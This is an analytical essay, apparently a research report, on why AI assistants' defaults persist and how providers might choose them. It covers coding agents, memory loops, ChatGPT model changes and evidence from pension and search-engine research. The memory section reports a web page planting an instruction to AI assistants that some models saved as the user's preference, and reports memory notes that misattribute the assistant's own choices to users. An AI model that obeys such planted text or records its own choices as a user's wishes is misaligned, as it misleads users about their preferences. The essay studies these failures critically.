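When agents copy existing code, one unexamined choice can become a pattern. Suppose an agent uses numeric IDs in the first file of a new project, as it usually does, and the owner accepts the file without noticing. In the next session, an agent finds that file and copies it. After twenty files, anyone reading the project would assume that the owner likes numeric IDs, and an agent would have good reason to use them again. Zhu and colleagues wrote the earlier code themselves, so they didn't observe this whole sequence, but the agents couldn't know who had made the earlier choice or why.

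The agents copied an unusual option 96 percent of the time when three files in the same part of the project used it, but only 4 percent of the time when the three files were in a parallel part. An accepted default might therefore persist in one part of a project without spreading to the rest.

A written rule easily overrides an agent's default. In a test with two of the agents, all the existing code used one option and the researchers wanted the other. With no guidance, the agents never switched. With an example of the preferred code, they succeeded in 38 of 60 runs, and with a sentence stating the rule and its priority over existing code, they succeeded in 59 of 60. In four real open-source projects, a rule in the agent's instruction file raised success from 0 to 117 out of 120. Overriding a default takes about one sentence, but the project's owner has to know that there is a default to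 override.

Many developers probably don't look closely at everything they let a coding agent do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The sample isn't representative, but if careful reviewers approve actions this way, approval is weak evidence that a developer wanted what the agent did.

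The first session may matter most in determining which software libraries a project uses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to public projects. Only 1.3 percent added a library that the project didn't already depend on, and much of the variety in those additions came from a few changes that set up entire new projects. An agent that starts a project can therefore choose many libraries at once, when the owner has the least experience with them, and later sessions will seldom revisit those choices.

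### The memory loop

A coding project keeps a default in its files. An assistant's memory can carry one into unrelated conversations.

The memory system may save the assistant's own choice as the user's preference, and the assistant then offers it again. Each time the user accepts it, the saved preference looks better supported, although the user has never compared the option with anything else.

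Researchers have found evidence for most of the links in this loop, starting with the saved note. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries donated by ChatGPT users and found that in 96 percent of cases the user had not explicitly asked to save anything. Most entries reflected what users had said, but one user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana." Another asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a fictional character. The saved entry listed the new job as creative director of a sustainable fashion brand, which the request hadn't mentioned. If the assistant picked that job, it stored its own choice among the user's saved memories.

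An assistant can also record a single request as a general preference. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five inexpensive models that wrote notes after each session. When the user had only asked for a two-line summary of one article, GLM-5.3 Flash recorded a general preference for brevity in 45 percent of sessions. In another test, a user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers while asking about something unrelated, such as a dinner menu. All five models usually saved this as a lasting trait.

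An AI assistant can save a preference that did not come from the user. When a web page contained a line telling AI assistants that the reader wanted very short answers without warnings, two of the five models saved this as the user's preference every time. Two others almost always ignored it, so the problem is avoidable.

Once a note is saved, many deployed assistants put it in front of every new question, along with all the other memories, according to *PersistBench* (2026). In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the answers. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and wrote a new question for each, on the same subject but in a different situation. For example, someone who likes Python for one kind of cloud program might ask which language to use for something else. The researchers then collected ten answers to each question.

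Without memory, all ten answers were effectively the same for about 6 percent of questions. With a memory system, this rose to about 34 percent, and the answers shifted toward the stored preference. Giving the models the full conversation history had almost no such effect on average. The narrowing seems to come from how memory systems condense and select from the history, so the model sees, for example, that a person likes Python without seeing all the circumstances. Asking the models for more varied answers barely helped.

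A stored note can also keep users from seeing the alternatives. In Cahyono's tests, the note "prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers missing a critical fact in every model, from 4 to 14 percent in Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16 to 64 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of those answers gave no sign that anything was missing. On questions that depended on the user's values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, some models also began picking an option without explaining the trade-off.

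Some memory tests reward assistants for repeating a user's past choices. In one question from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user who has recently enjoyed jasmine tea asks what to pick up at the weekend. The test counts suggesting jasmine tea again as correct and suggesting something completely new as wrong. That is reasonable for someone who has said she loves the tea, but it would be much less reasonable if she had merely drunk tea that the assistant suggested.

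If an assistant remembers users' choices, its records could make them look loyal to a library they don't prefer. Suppose it picks Alder for 60 percent of new projects and Birch for the rest, and its users have no preference and accept either. Without memory, about 8 percent of users would get Alder five times in a row. With a memory that repeats whatever they accepted first, 60 percent would get Alder all five times and the other 40 percent would get Birch every time. The opposite-default test would expose the lack of preference, because users would stay with either library at the same rate.

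One remedy is to record where each note came from. The memory system in *Reglos* (2026) labels each note as the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said, and links it to the original messages. That would help with Alder, as long as the system didn't relabel the assistant's suggestion as the user's belief once the user went along with it.

No study here has followed the whole loop with real users. Tan and colleagues used fixed conversation histories, so they couldn't see whether answers narrow further with each round. Cahyono's models saved notes after every session, while commercial assistants may be more selective. The loop is plausible and its parts are well tested, but the size of its effect over a year of ordinary use is unknown.

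### What happened when ChatGPT's default changed

AI providers sometimes change a default for millions of people at once, much as employers change the defaults in pension plans, but usually without a comparison group. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, software that selects a model to answer each question. Before that, people who wanted a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, generally had to pick it from a menu.

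Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, noted how few people had used the old menu to upgrade. The increases look like a default effect of more than 6 percentage points for free users and 17 for subscribers, although the models changed at the same time.

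The extra users of reasoning models hadn't necessarily wanted them. The Decoder reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the router reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users. If the source is right, some people responded to an unwelcome default by using ChatGPT less, and a stay rate calculated only from the remaining users would leave them out. By August 2026, deeper reasoning was opt-in again for free users, who had to press a "Think" button to get it, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

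The GPT-5 launch also removed GPT-4o, which many people were used to. After complaints, OpenAI brought it back for paid users, according to Altman, who is quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

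The 0.1 percent figure may understate how many people had come to prefer the old model, because it is a share of all users, including the free users who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty were paying, it would amount to 2 percent of those with the option. Inertia also now favored the new model, just as it favored British job changers staying out of the plan. And OpenAI had made its newer models warmer in response to the complaints, so some people may have got what they liked about GPT-4o without selecting it.

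The people who kept choosing GPT-4o clearly preferred it, since they chose it over the new default. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o had made them feel it. We can't tell from the figures whether months of having it as the default created that attachment, because no similar group had started with another model.

OpenAI's later model withdrawals are even less informative. The *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe o3 and GPT-4.5 as having "limited usage", but by then only paying users could reach them, through a settings menu. OpenAI also moves existing conversations to a newer model when it withdraws one (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), so users go from one default to the next without making an active choice.

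### Which findings pass the tests

| Evidence | Random assignment | Later choice | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored books | Yes | The same book or a dollar | One session |
| Five-minute conversations | Yes | AI or a human, stated only | One session |
| Daily conversations | Yes, by topic | Whether to choose AI, stated only | 28 days |
| Affirming AI | Yes | Ratings of whom to ask | Three weeks |
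| Coding agents and memory | Yes, but without human users | None | Not applicable |
| Reasoning router | No | None | Shortly after launch |
| GPT-4o | No | Real, but only for paying users | About five months |

Only the emotional-support studies come close to showing an induced preference. The best estimate comes from the 28-day study, in which willingness to choose an AI rose about 13 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group. This result passes the active-choice test only weakly, because people answered a question and didn't have to act on their answer. No comparable figure exists for assistants' everyday defaults, such as a recommended product, a software library or the length of an answer.

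There is even less evidence on whether preferences carry over to a new setting. Results from the non-personal group are weak evidence that preferences don't spread easily from one topic to another. Nobody in these studies moved to a different assistant or a blank computer, where the old default would no longer have applied.

Twenty-eight days is also very short by pension research standards. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, auto-enrolled employees were still leaving the default contribution rate in their second year, so a one-month study would have missed most of the departures. An assistant's default model may not last long enough for researchers to measure how many users keep it for two years. ChatGPT's free users, for example, got one new default model in May 2026 and another in August. A long study would have to follow something that can outlast the model, such as a library in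 a user's code or a note in the assistant's memory.

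## Estimating the persistence of one assistant default

Nobody has followed an assistant's everyday defaults for long enough to know what share of users keep them, let alone what share come to prefer them. A provider choosing a default can still make a rough estimate by starting from the closest case researchers have measured.

1. Name the default, the alternative and the date at which to count who has stayed.
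2. Choose the closest measured case. It should involve real people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which tests shopping agents on invented customers, warns that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for humans.
3. Estimate the stay rate, counting everyone who got the default.
4. Subtract the people who would have chosen the option anyway.
5. Split the rest into people who have come to prefer the option and people who would pick something else but haven't left.
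6. Adjust for the ways in which the assistant differs from the measured case.
7. State a range, and say which input affects it most.

The fifth step is the hardest because usage records look the same for both kinds of people. The search-engine experiment is the best guide to that step.

### Splitting the search results

In the default-change group, 81 percent accepted payment to switch to Bing, and 46 percent of those people were still using it after two months, which is 37 percent of the whole group. This calculation assumes that nobody who refused the money moved to Bing later. Allcott and colleagues put Bing's share of the whole group's searches late in the study at 40 percent, so the assumption introduces little error.

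Very few of these people would have chosen Bing anyway, since only 1.2 percent of the active-choice group did. One way to estimate why they kept it is to use the exit survey, in which 38 percent of the people who had kept Bing said they wanted to and 42 percent said they forgot to change back or found it too much effort. Applying these shares to the 37 percent gives about 14 points for preference, 16 for inertia and 7 for other reasons.

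This split assumes that people explained their choices accurately and that nobody ticked both answers, although the survey let them tick more than one. Someone with no strong feelings might have ticked the first option, "I wanted to keep using Bing", to explain two months of use.

The switch-bonus group provides a check that doesn't depend on people's explanations. In that group, 58 percent accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, and 33 percent of those chose it afterward, which is 19 percent of the group. Subtracting the 1.2 percent who chose Bing without a trial leaves about 18 percentage points. This estimate assumes that people learn about as much from two weeks of paid use as the default-change group learned. It also assumes that nobody who refused the money would have come to like Bing, so 18 may be too low.

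A third method compares Bing's share of searches late in the study across whole groups. The share was 40 percent after the default change, 22 percent after a trial and a required choice, and 2.5 percent after a required choice alone. This method is valid only if the groups differ only in experience and inertia, but more people tried Bing in the default-change group.

| Method | Would have chosen Bing anyway | Came to prefer it | Kept it for other reasons |
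|---|---|---|---|
| Exit survey | 1 point | 13 points | 23 points, including 16 of admitted inertia |
| Choices after a trial | 1 point | 18 points | 18 points |
| Shares of whole groups | 2.5 points | 19.5 points | 18 points |

Between a third and a half of the people who kept Bing had therefore come to prefer it. The default-change group had only 136 people, so the gap in the last row, estimated at 18 points, could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28.

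A default that a provider imposes also reaches people who would have refused the $10. Allcott and colleagues' model allows for this, and a slightly broader version of their formula works for assistants:

S = q + (1 − q) × A1

Here q is the share of people who stay whatever they prefer, because they never think about leaving or don't find it worth the effort. A1 is the share who would pick the option in an active choice after having had it. The model's estimates for Chrome users are 34 percent for q and 18 percent for A1, so if Bing were everyone's default, about 46 percent would stay with it. Only about 3 percent would pick Bing without having tried it, so the induced preference is 15 points. The remaining 28 points of the 46 are people who would rather have Google. Compared with the paid offer, imposing the default raises the stay rate only by adding people who don't want Bing.

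The formula assumes that people who never leave like the option as often as everyone else does. The Medicare records suggest that many people stay with a default that suits them badly, even though we might expect those who dislike it most to leave first.

### Why a constant leaving rate misleads

In the search experiment, 34 percent of those who had accepted the two-day offer were no longer using Bing after a week. The leaving rate fell to about 9 percent in the second week and then averaged about 4 percent a week, so 46 percent were still using Bing after two months. A provider with only the first week of data might have assumed a constant leaving rate and predicted about 3 percent.

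The leaving rate can fall without anyone changing their mind. Imagine 100 users, of whom 50 will never leave and 50 have a 68 percent chance of leaving each week. In the first week, 34 leave. Only 16 of the remaining 66 are likely to leave at all, and about 11 of them go in the second week. The rate has halved, from 34 to 17 percent, because most of the people inclined to leave have already gone.

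Subscription businesses see the same pattern. In *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018) note that the retention rate of a group of customers typically rises over time. A standard model explains this entirely by differences between customers, and they extend it so that each customer's own chance of leaving can change too. A model of assistant defaults probably has to allow for both differences between users and changes in each user, who can get used to a software library or grow tired of long answers.

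Dividing people into those who will leave and those who won't gives a better projection, but two weeks of data may still be too little. If L is the share who never leave and r is the weekly leaving rate among the others, the stay rate after w weeks is:

S(w) = L + (1 − L) × (1 − r)^w

Among people who accepted the offer, 66 percent were still using Bing after one week and 60 percent after two. Fitting the formula to those figures gives a final level of 59 percent, well above the 46 percent observed at two months. The forecast was more accurate for Bing's share of the whole group's searches, which fell from 73 percent during the paid days to 50 and then 44 percent. Those figures imply a final level of 42 percent, and the actual level was 40 percent.

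Forecasts beyond two months are even less certain. If the people who had accepted kept leaving at 4 percent a week, only about 8 percent of them would still have Bing after a year. But Bing's share in the whole group stopped falling after about four weeks, which suggests a much higher figure. A provider should keep measuring until the stay rate levels off.

### How assistants differ from pensions

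Pension records may help estimate how long an assistant's default will last because they cover years rather than weeks, but six differences between pensions and assistants affect the comparison. Some would lead us to overestimate how long the assistant's default will last, and others to underestimate it.

| How an assistant differs | Effect on the stay rate | Effect on induced preference |
|---|---|---|
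| Many more occasions to leave | Lowers it | Little |
| Quick feedback | Lowers it for a bad default, raises it for a good one | Makes it larger, in either direction |
| One sentence is enough to leave | Lowers it | Little |
| The assistant gives reasons | Raises it | Raises it while the user trusts the assistant |
| Memory | Usually raises it | Can make it look larger than it is |
| The assistant acts unattended | Raises it | Moves it toward zero |

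Savers might think about their pension a few times a year, while many people use AI every day. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported daily use. Each use is a chance to leave the default, but users may not reconsider it each time. People in the default-change group searched the web often, and many still forgot to switch back.

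Users can also recognize a bad answer within seconds, while they may need decades to recognize a bad pension fund. But their early reactions can differ from their later preferences. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people's first conversation with an AI that sought a personal relationship was 11 percentage points more engaging than with an AI that avoided one. The appeal faded with use, while helpfulness ratings held steady. A provider that measured preference in the first week would have overestimated how much people later liked the relationship-seeking style.

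Leaving a default is often as easy as typing "shorter, please", and people do correct assistants. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used an AI model to classify users' messages in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. After the fifth turn, 83 percent of the messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer. Conversations may get that long because the answers need correcting, so the typical user probably corrects the assistant less often. A correction may also apply to only one answer, which makes it a much weaker rejection of the default than changing a pension contribution.

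Whether such a correction lasts depends on the assistant's memory, which can preserve a user's request as well as the assistant's own choice. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether personal agents remember how people like to be answered. If an agent forgets, someone who asks for short answers on Monday gets long ones again on Tuesday and may give up after a few attempts, so bad memory can also raise the stay rate.

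The experiment with sponsored books showed that the reasons an assistant gives can matter a great deal. A pension form rarely includes reasons for its default, and it can't respond to a saver's objections.

Unattended action does the most to cancel the first three differences. An agent that orders supplies overnight gives its user no chance to object and little to judge. The user will probably keep whatever the agent picked, but is unlikely to come to like a choice they haven't noticed.

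### Three estimates

The ranges below are estimates, based on judgement, of where each default would stand after six months if the provider didn't change it. The stay rates come from the formula above, with A1 equal to A0 plus P, and are rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

| Default | Stay whatever they prefer (q) | Would choose it anyway (A0) | Induced preference (P) | Stay rate (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
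| The shop a purchasing agent uses | 50–75% | 20–30% | 0 to 10 points | 60–85% |
| The library a coding assistant installs | 70–90% | 20–30% | 0 to 15 points | 75–95% |
| Long answers | 20–40% | 50–65% | −5 to 5 points | 55–80% |

The stay rates for the shop and for long answers are similar. But at the midpoints of the ranges, about 44 percent of all users would be keeping a shop they wouldn't pick from an open list, compared with 13 percent for long answers and 54 percent for the library.

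### The shop a purchasing agent uses

Suppose a user asks an agent to keep the house supplied with batteries and printer paper but doesn't say where to buy them. The agent buys from one of several comparable shops, one that perhaps a quarter of users would have chosen themselves. That share would be much higher for a shop most people already use.

The search experiment is the closest measured case, but its 34 percent is too low for q. People see their search engine whenever they look something up, while a user whose agent does the shopping may see only a parcel and a line on a card statement. The Medicare members who let the program move them to a new plan suggest that q could be higher than 75 percent. But insurance plans are much harder to compare than shops, so those members' inertia is probably an upper limit.

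Induced preference should be lower than the 15 points in the search model. Google users had underestimated Bing, while most shoppers know roughly what to expect from a shop, and the batteries are the same everywhere.

The default itself may change, though. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affects what shopping agents pick, and that the effect differs between models. Agents were much more likely to choose a product with an "Overall Pick" badge and less likely to choose one labeled "Sponsored". Their choices also shifted when providers upgraded the models. A shop could therefore lose half its orders after an update even if no user decided to leave, and those losses shouldn't count against the stay rate.

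The stay rate depends most on whether users see each purchase before it happens. Moving q from 50 to 75 percent adds about 17 points, while moving any other input across its range adds about 4 points. Induced preference depends more on whether the shops differ in ways that users notice, such as late deliveries or difficult returns.

### The library a coding assistant installs

In the invented case, a coding assistant installs the charting library Alder at the start of a project. The closest measured case for the stay rate is a default pension fund, because both defaults are easy to overlook. At the British company with the 12 percent default contribution rate, two-thirds of employees had never left the default fund after a year.

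A library is probably even harder to replace, because more and more code comes to depend on it. Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* that an agent can also install a package without mentioning it in its reply, so that the owner finds out only from a later security or license check.

Such a check might prompt the owner to reconsider. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes that agents and people had made to the packages their projects use. Agents picked versions with known security flaws 2.46 percent of the time. On balance, their changes made security worse, while people's changes improved it. But an owner who gets a warning can often install a newer version of the same library rather than replace it. Agents also make it easier to switch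 to another library, since they can rewrite the code that depends on the old one.

Not every assistant has one fixed library for each job. Twist and Zhang found 3,988 different outside packages in 7,888 proposed changes. Defaults can also change abruptly with a new model. Lulla and colleagues describe a survey by Ong and Vikati, who sent 2,430 open-ended requests to three versions of Anthropic's Claude Code. Between two versions, the recommended database tool changed entirely from Prisma to its rival Drizzle. A user could therefore end up with one project built on Prisma and another on Drizzle without having chosen either tool.

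The 75 to 95 percent range therefore applies only to the project where the assistant installed Alder. In a new project with a different default and no memory of the old one, far fewer users would probably ask for Alder by name.

The stay rate depends most on how much code uses Alder, because that largely determines how many people find it worthwhile to leave. Induced preference depends mainly on how much of the code users read or write themselves. Someone who works with Alder's commands every day may come to like them, while someone who only looks at the finished charts learns little about the library and should have an induced preference near zero.

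### The length of answers

Counting the users who prefer long answers requires a definition of "long". *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) suggests a useful definition for questions that need only a short answer. It measures how much an assistant writes beyond the shortest answer that raters still find correct, clear and sufficient. The alternative to the long default would then be an answer close to that minimum.

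Many people would probably choose longer answers even without the default. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length influenced people's ratings more than any other feature of the answers. At least 24 percent of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, while 7 percent asked for a shorter one. *PRISM-X* (2026) also found that people tended to prefer longer answers when they compared models.

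Those findings might suggest a figure above 65 percent for A0, but people who reward detail in a study may not want it every time they ask for a boiling point. The number of requests for more detail also depends on how long the answers were to begin with. But such requests do seem to reflect lasting tastes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations also gave length less weight when they rated other conversations.

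Because users see the length of every answer and can object in a few words, q should be close to or below the search estimate. It is unlikely to be near zero, since some users will skim the extra paragraphs instead of complaining and others won't know that they can change the setting permanently.

The stay rate for long answers depends most on how many people would have chosen them anyway. Raising that share from 50 to 65 percent adds about 10 points to the stay rate, slightly more than varying q across its whole range. Induced preference could work for or against long answers, because some users will come to rely on the extra explanation and others will tire of it. It depends most on whether users have had short answers for long enough to compare. A provider could test this by giving a random group short answers for a month before asking everyone to choose.

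## Deciding what an assistant should offer first

Even if the people who write an assistant's rules know roughly how many users will keep a default, they still have to decide which default to set, or whether to set one at all. They have five main ways to handle something the user has left open.

| First offer | Works best when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One default for everyone | Users want much the same thing, or know less about it than the provider does | A readable font in a chart |
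| A default fitted to the user | Users differ in ways the assistant can reliably observe | Replying in the language of the question |
| A question first | Users differ, know what they want, and would find a wrong guess hard to undo | The library for a long project |
| Several options with no favorite | Users differ, and the provider earns more from some options | Running shoes |
| A default that expires, followed by a question | Users can't judge an option until they have used it, and can easily drop it | The length of answers |

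The stakes and the difficulty of undoing a choice matter because a question takes up everyone's time, while a wrong guess hurts only the people who wanted something else. Suppose a question takes each user k seconds, the assistant would guess wrong for a share w of users, and a wrong guess costs each of them h seconds on average. Asking saves time overall if:

k < w × h

Suppose asking users what they want takes 10 seconds, and half of them want something other than the assistant's guess. If the guess is the color of a chart, which takes 10 seconds to change, the average user loses 5 seconds when the assistant guesses, so it shouldn't ask. If the guess is a library that takes an hour to replace, the average user loses 30 minutes, so it should ask. The calculation should also include users who never replace the wrong library, since they may lose more time working with it than they would have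 spent replacing it.

### When a question beats a default

Economists have made this comparison more carefully for pensions. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studies a financial services company that, until November 1997, gave new employees 30 days to state on a form whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Only about 5 percent failed to return the form. The company then moved enrollment to a telephone line, mainly for convenience, and unintentionally turned an active choice into an opt-in plan.

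Three months after hiring, enrollment was 28 percentage points higher among employees who had to choose than among those who had to opt in. On average, employees who had to choose immediately picked savings rates that the opt-in group took up to thirty months to reach. Many people in the opt-in group evidently wanted to save but hadn't got around to it.

To find out when an employer should require a choice, Carroll and colleagues built a model in which each employee has an ideal savings rate s and starts at a default d. Until she changes it, she loses an amount L in every period:

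L = κ(s − d)²

Here κ sets how much she loses from a given gap. The effort of changing the rate varies from one period to the next, so waiting for a quiet week can make sense. But she may also procrastinate. The model represents this with a number β, which is 1 for someone who gives future losses their full weight and lower for someone who favors the present.

A procrastinator loses little by waiting if her default is close to her ideal rate, and changes it at once if it is very far off. The people who lose most have a default in between, which is bad enough to hurt them every month but not bad enough to make them act. In the model, the best policy depends on how many people are in this middle group.

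If employees want similar rates and procrastinate little, the employer should put the default in the middle of the range. If they want very different rates and procrastinate a lot, it should require them to choose a rate themselves. If they want different rates but procrastinate only mildly, the best default can be near one end of the range, where it suits some people and pushes the rest to choose their own rate promptly.

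An assistant's users can get stuck in the same middle group. Users who find the answers far too long will probably object on the first day, but those who find them only a little too long may skim them for a year.

The model assumes that people know what they want better than their employer does. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of savings rates but not of investments, for which they recommend a well-chosen default. A beginner who has never heard of Alder or Birch is like an employee choosing between bond funds. Asking her to pick a charting library would burden her without giving the assistant useful information, but she can say whether she wants the code explained.

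### Fitting the default to the user

When a default is fitted to each group of users, the people who share it differ less. Some pension plans already do this by choosing a fund according to the saver's age, which the employer knows and which directly affects how much risk makes sense. The choice between setting a default and asking then has to be made within each group. If 40-year-olds still want very different savings rates, knowing that someone is 40 doesn't remove the need to ask.

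Assistants have much more information about their users than employers have about their employees, but some of it may be a record of the assistants' own earlier choices. Details about the person may also be less useful than details about the task. In *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 professional developers about 33 possible settings. Demand was high for control over things like response length, but the developers considered many persona-based settings unnecessary. They also distinguished between stable defaults for a project and quick changes for one task. A coding assistant could therefore start with the project's existing code and instructions when setting defaults, rather than the user's job title and personality.

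### Why the default that fewest people leave is usually a good one

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed the simpler rule of picking the default that the fewest people opt out of. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) shows when this rule is approximately right.

Someone who stays with a default avoids the cost of leaving, which we can call γ. In return, she puts up with an option that isn't quite what she wants. She stays as long as the loss, discounted by β, is smaller than γ, so the largest loss she will accept is γ/β. If people's ideal options are spread smoothly around the default and leaving is cheap, the average loss among those who stay is a third of that maximum. The average net benefit of staying is therefore:

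γ − γ/(3β) = γ × (1 − 1/(3β))

If leaving the default costs $30, people who don't procrastinate (β = 1) stay when staying loses them up to $30. Those who stay lose $10 on average, so they are $20 better off than if they had left. Severe procrastinators (β = 0.25) accept losses of up to $120. Those who stay lose $40 on average, which makes them $10 worse off than if they had left. The provider should therefore keep as many people at the default as possible when β is above one-third. When β is lower, the best default is one that most people leave, which works much like requiring a choice.

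Many of an assistant's choices are from a short menu, such as three libraries, rather than a continuous range, such as savings rates. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell show that minimizing opt-outs is a more reliable rule for short menus. When switching is easy, most people who keep the default wanted it anyway, so they lose nothing by staying. The provider should follow the rule even if people procrastinate badly, but it should give more weight to people who find switching hard. Suppose 40 percent of users are experts who want Birch and could switch in a minute, and 35 percent are beginners who want Alder and would need half an hour. Alder is the better default, although fewer people want it.

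### Where the rule fails

Minimizing opt-outs works less well when users' preferences cluster around two different options. If half of them want two-sentence answers and half want a full page, a half-page default may suit nobody, but nearly everyone may keep it because neither group dislikes it enough to change it. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell simulated preferences like these. In the worst cases, where opting out was difficult enough that only 40 percent of people did it, minimizing opt-outs achieved 75 to 80 percent of the possible gain. When opting out was easier, the rule achieved nearly all of the gain.

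In another simulation, opting out was most burdensome for the people who wanted the highest savings rates. Counting every opt-out equally always achieved less than 95 percent of the possible gain. Weighting each opt-out by its burden achieved more than 99 percent once more than half of people were opting out.

A more serious problem for assistants is that some people never leave any default. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell warn that their results don't apply to such people, who made up 34 percent of users in the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues' estimate. A provider that counts opt-outs will learn nothing about what these users want. It could also reduce opt-outs by hiding the setting, which would make its default look better while making its users worse off.

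The provider can largely avoid these problems by first requiring a random sample of users to make an active choice, as Bernheim and Mueller Gastell suggest. The sample will include people who would never have changed a default, and their answers don't depend on how hard the setting is to find. If there are only a few options, the most popular answer is a reasonable default, unless switching would be much harder for the people who want something else.

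### When the provider thinks users choose badly

So far we have assumed that the best option for a person is the one she would pick for herself. Employers and governments often doubt this when it comes to retirement saving. Zhong (2021), in *Optimal Default Retirement Saving Policies*, studied OregonSaves, a state program that automatically enrolls workers whose employers offer no pension. The program started people at 5 percent of pay, with no employer match, and Zhong estimated that the best default rate was 7 percent.

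Two concerns about workers affect this estimate in opposite ways. An unattractive default can push workers into choosing if they procrastinate, but if they would choose to save too little, the default should be attractive enough that they stay with it.

OregonSaves records show how easily people can abandon a default. Each January, the program raises savings rates by one percentage point unless the worker objects. According to *Optimal Default Retirement Savings* (2021), a later version of Zhong's paper, 47 percent of the workers at the 5 percent default in 2019 had chosen a rate below the new 6 percent within three months. In 2020 the figure was 57 percent. Some of them may have gone back to 5 percent. Still, these workers had all looked passive, and a small change to their pay got about half of them to act.

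The 7 percent figure is shaky. To judge whether workers would save too little, Zhong used 143 workers' answers to hypothetical questions about money now and money later. The answers showed almost no bias toward the present. The calculation also depends on a judgment about how much a dollar saved is worth to workers with different incomes, and another planner could reasonably judge this differently.

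An assistant's provider faces a similar problem with affirming advice, which a small majority of people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose after trying the alternatives. A provider that makes a more challenging style the default acts like a government that wants people to save more. That may be right, but the provider should say that it is overriding what many users would choose and give its evidence that the default is better for them.

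### Letting people try an option before they choose

Asking people to choose works badly when they have mistaken ideas about the alternatives. Allcott and colleagues used their model of search engines to simulate several policies for American desktop users, counting only Google and Bing.

| Policy | Google's share | Average effect on users, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | None |
| A choice screen when Chrome is installed | 87.6% | Gain of $0.07 |
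| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | Loss of $72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | Gain of $0.06 |

The choice screen at installation barely changes Google's share, because most Chrome users already believe Google is better. Permanently making Bing the default cuts Google's share by 39 percentage points, but many of the users it moves strongly prefer Google and never switch back. The $73 loss assumes that no user values one search engine over the other by more than $25 per two weeks, and raising that limit to $50 increases the loss to about $110. A two-week trial of Bing followed by a choice cuts Google's share by 15 points with almost no loss to users.

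Asking users to choose can benefit them even if it barely changes market shares. In another simulation, every user made an active choice, including users of Edge, the Microsoft browser whose default search engine is Bing. Google's share rose by only 0.2 percentage points, but users gained an average of $5.47 a year. Nearly all of the gain went to Edge users, who gained about $42 each because many of them had been using Bing while preferring Google.

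The trial is almost free only because it rarely happens. Allcott and colleagues assume that people have one every six years, when they replace their computers. The study's figures imply that two weeks with Bing as the default cost the average Chrome user about $3.20, and that choosing better afterward gains that user about 61 cents a year. The trial therefore takes more than five years to pay for itself. If it happened every year, the average Chrome user would lose about $2.60 a year.

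That is a problem for assistants, whose default models can change several times a year. Users would probably lose more than they gained from a forced trial with each new model. A trial makes more sense for a lasting preference, such as answer length, and the provider can shorten it by showing two versions of the same answer side by side. Software libraries are poorly suited to trials, because after two weeks the user would have code that depends on the library.

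### What developers' published rules settle

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) aims to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to customize the assistant, within limits of safety and feasibility. This aim favors defaults that people can easily change, but it doesn't determine which of them to choose.

Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier version of the Spec let businesses that build on OpenAI's models set content preferences, but barred them from presenting the assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. That version also barred the assistant from steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting important viewpoints. A travel company could therefore have its assistant suggest trains first, but the assistant couldn't present this as an impartial comparison.

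Anthropic's constitution for Claude says more generally that Claude should consider whether people would, on reflection, endorse how they rely on it, and that influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong.

Honesty rules of this kind don't determine which option an assistant should offer first. If four pairs of running shoes are equally good, an honest assistant still has to name one first. Disclosure may not be enough either, since labels did little to make the chatbot less persuasive in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study. When a provider earns more from one option, a stricter rule would stop the assistant from arguing harder for that option than for the others.

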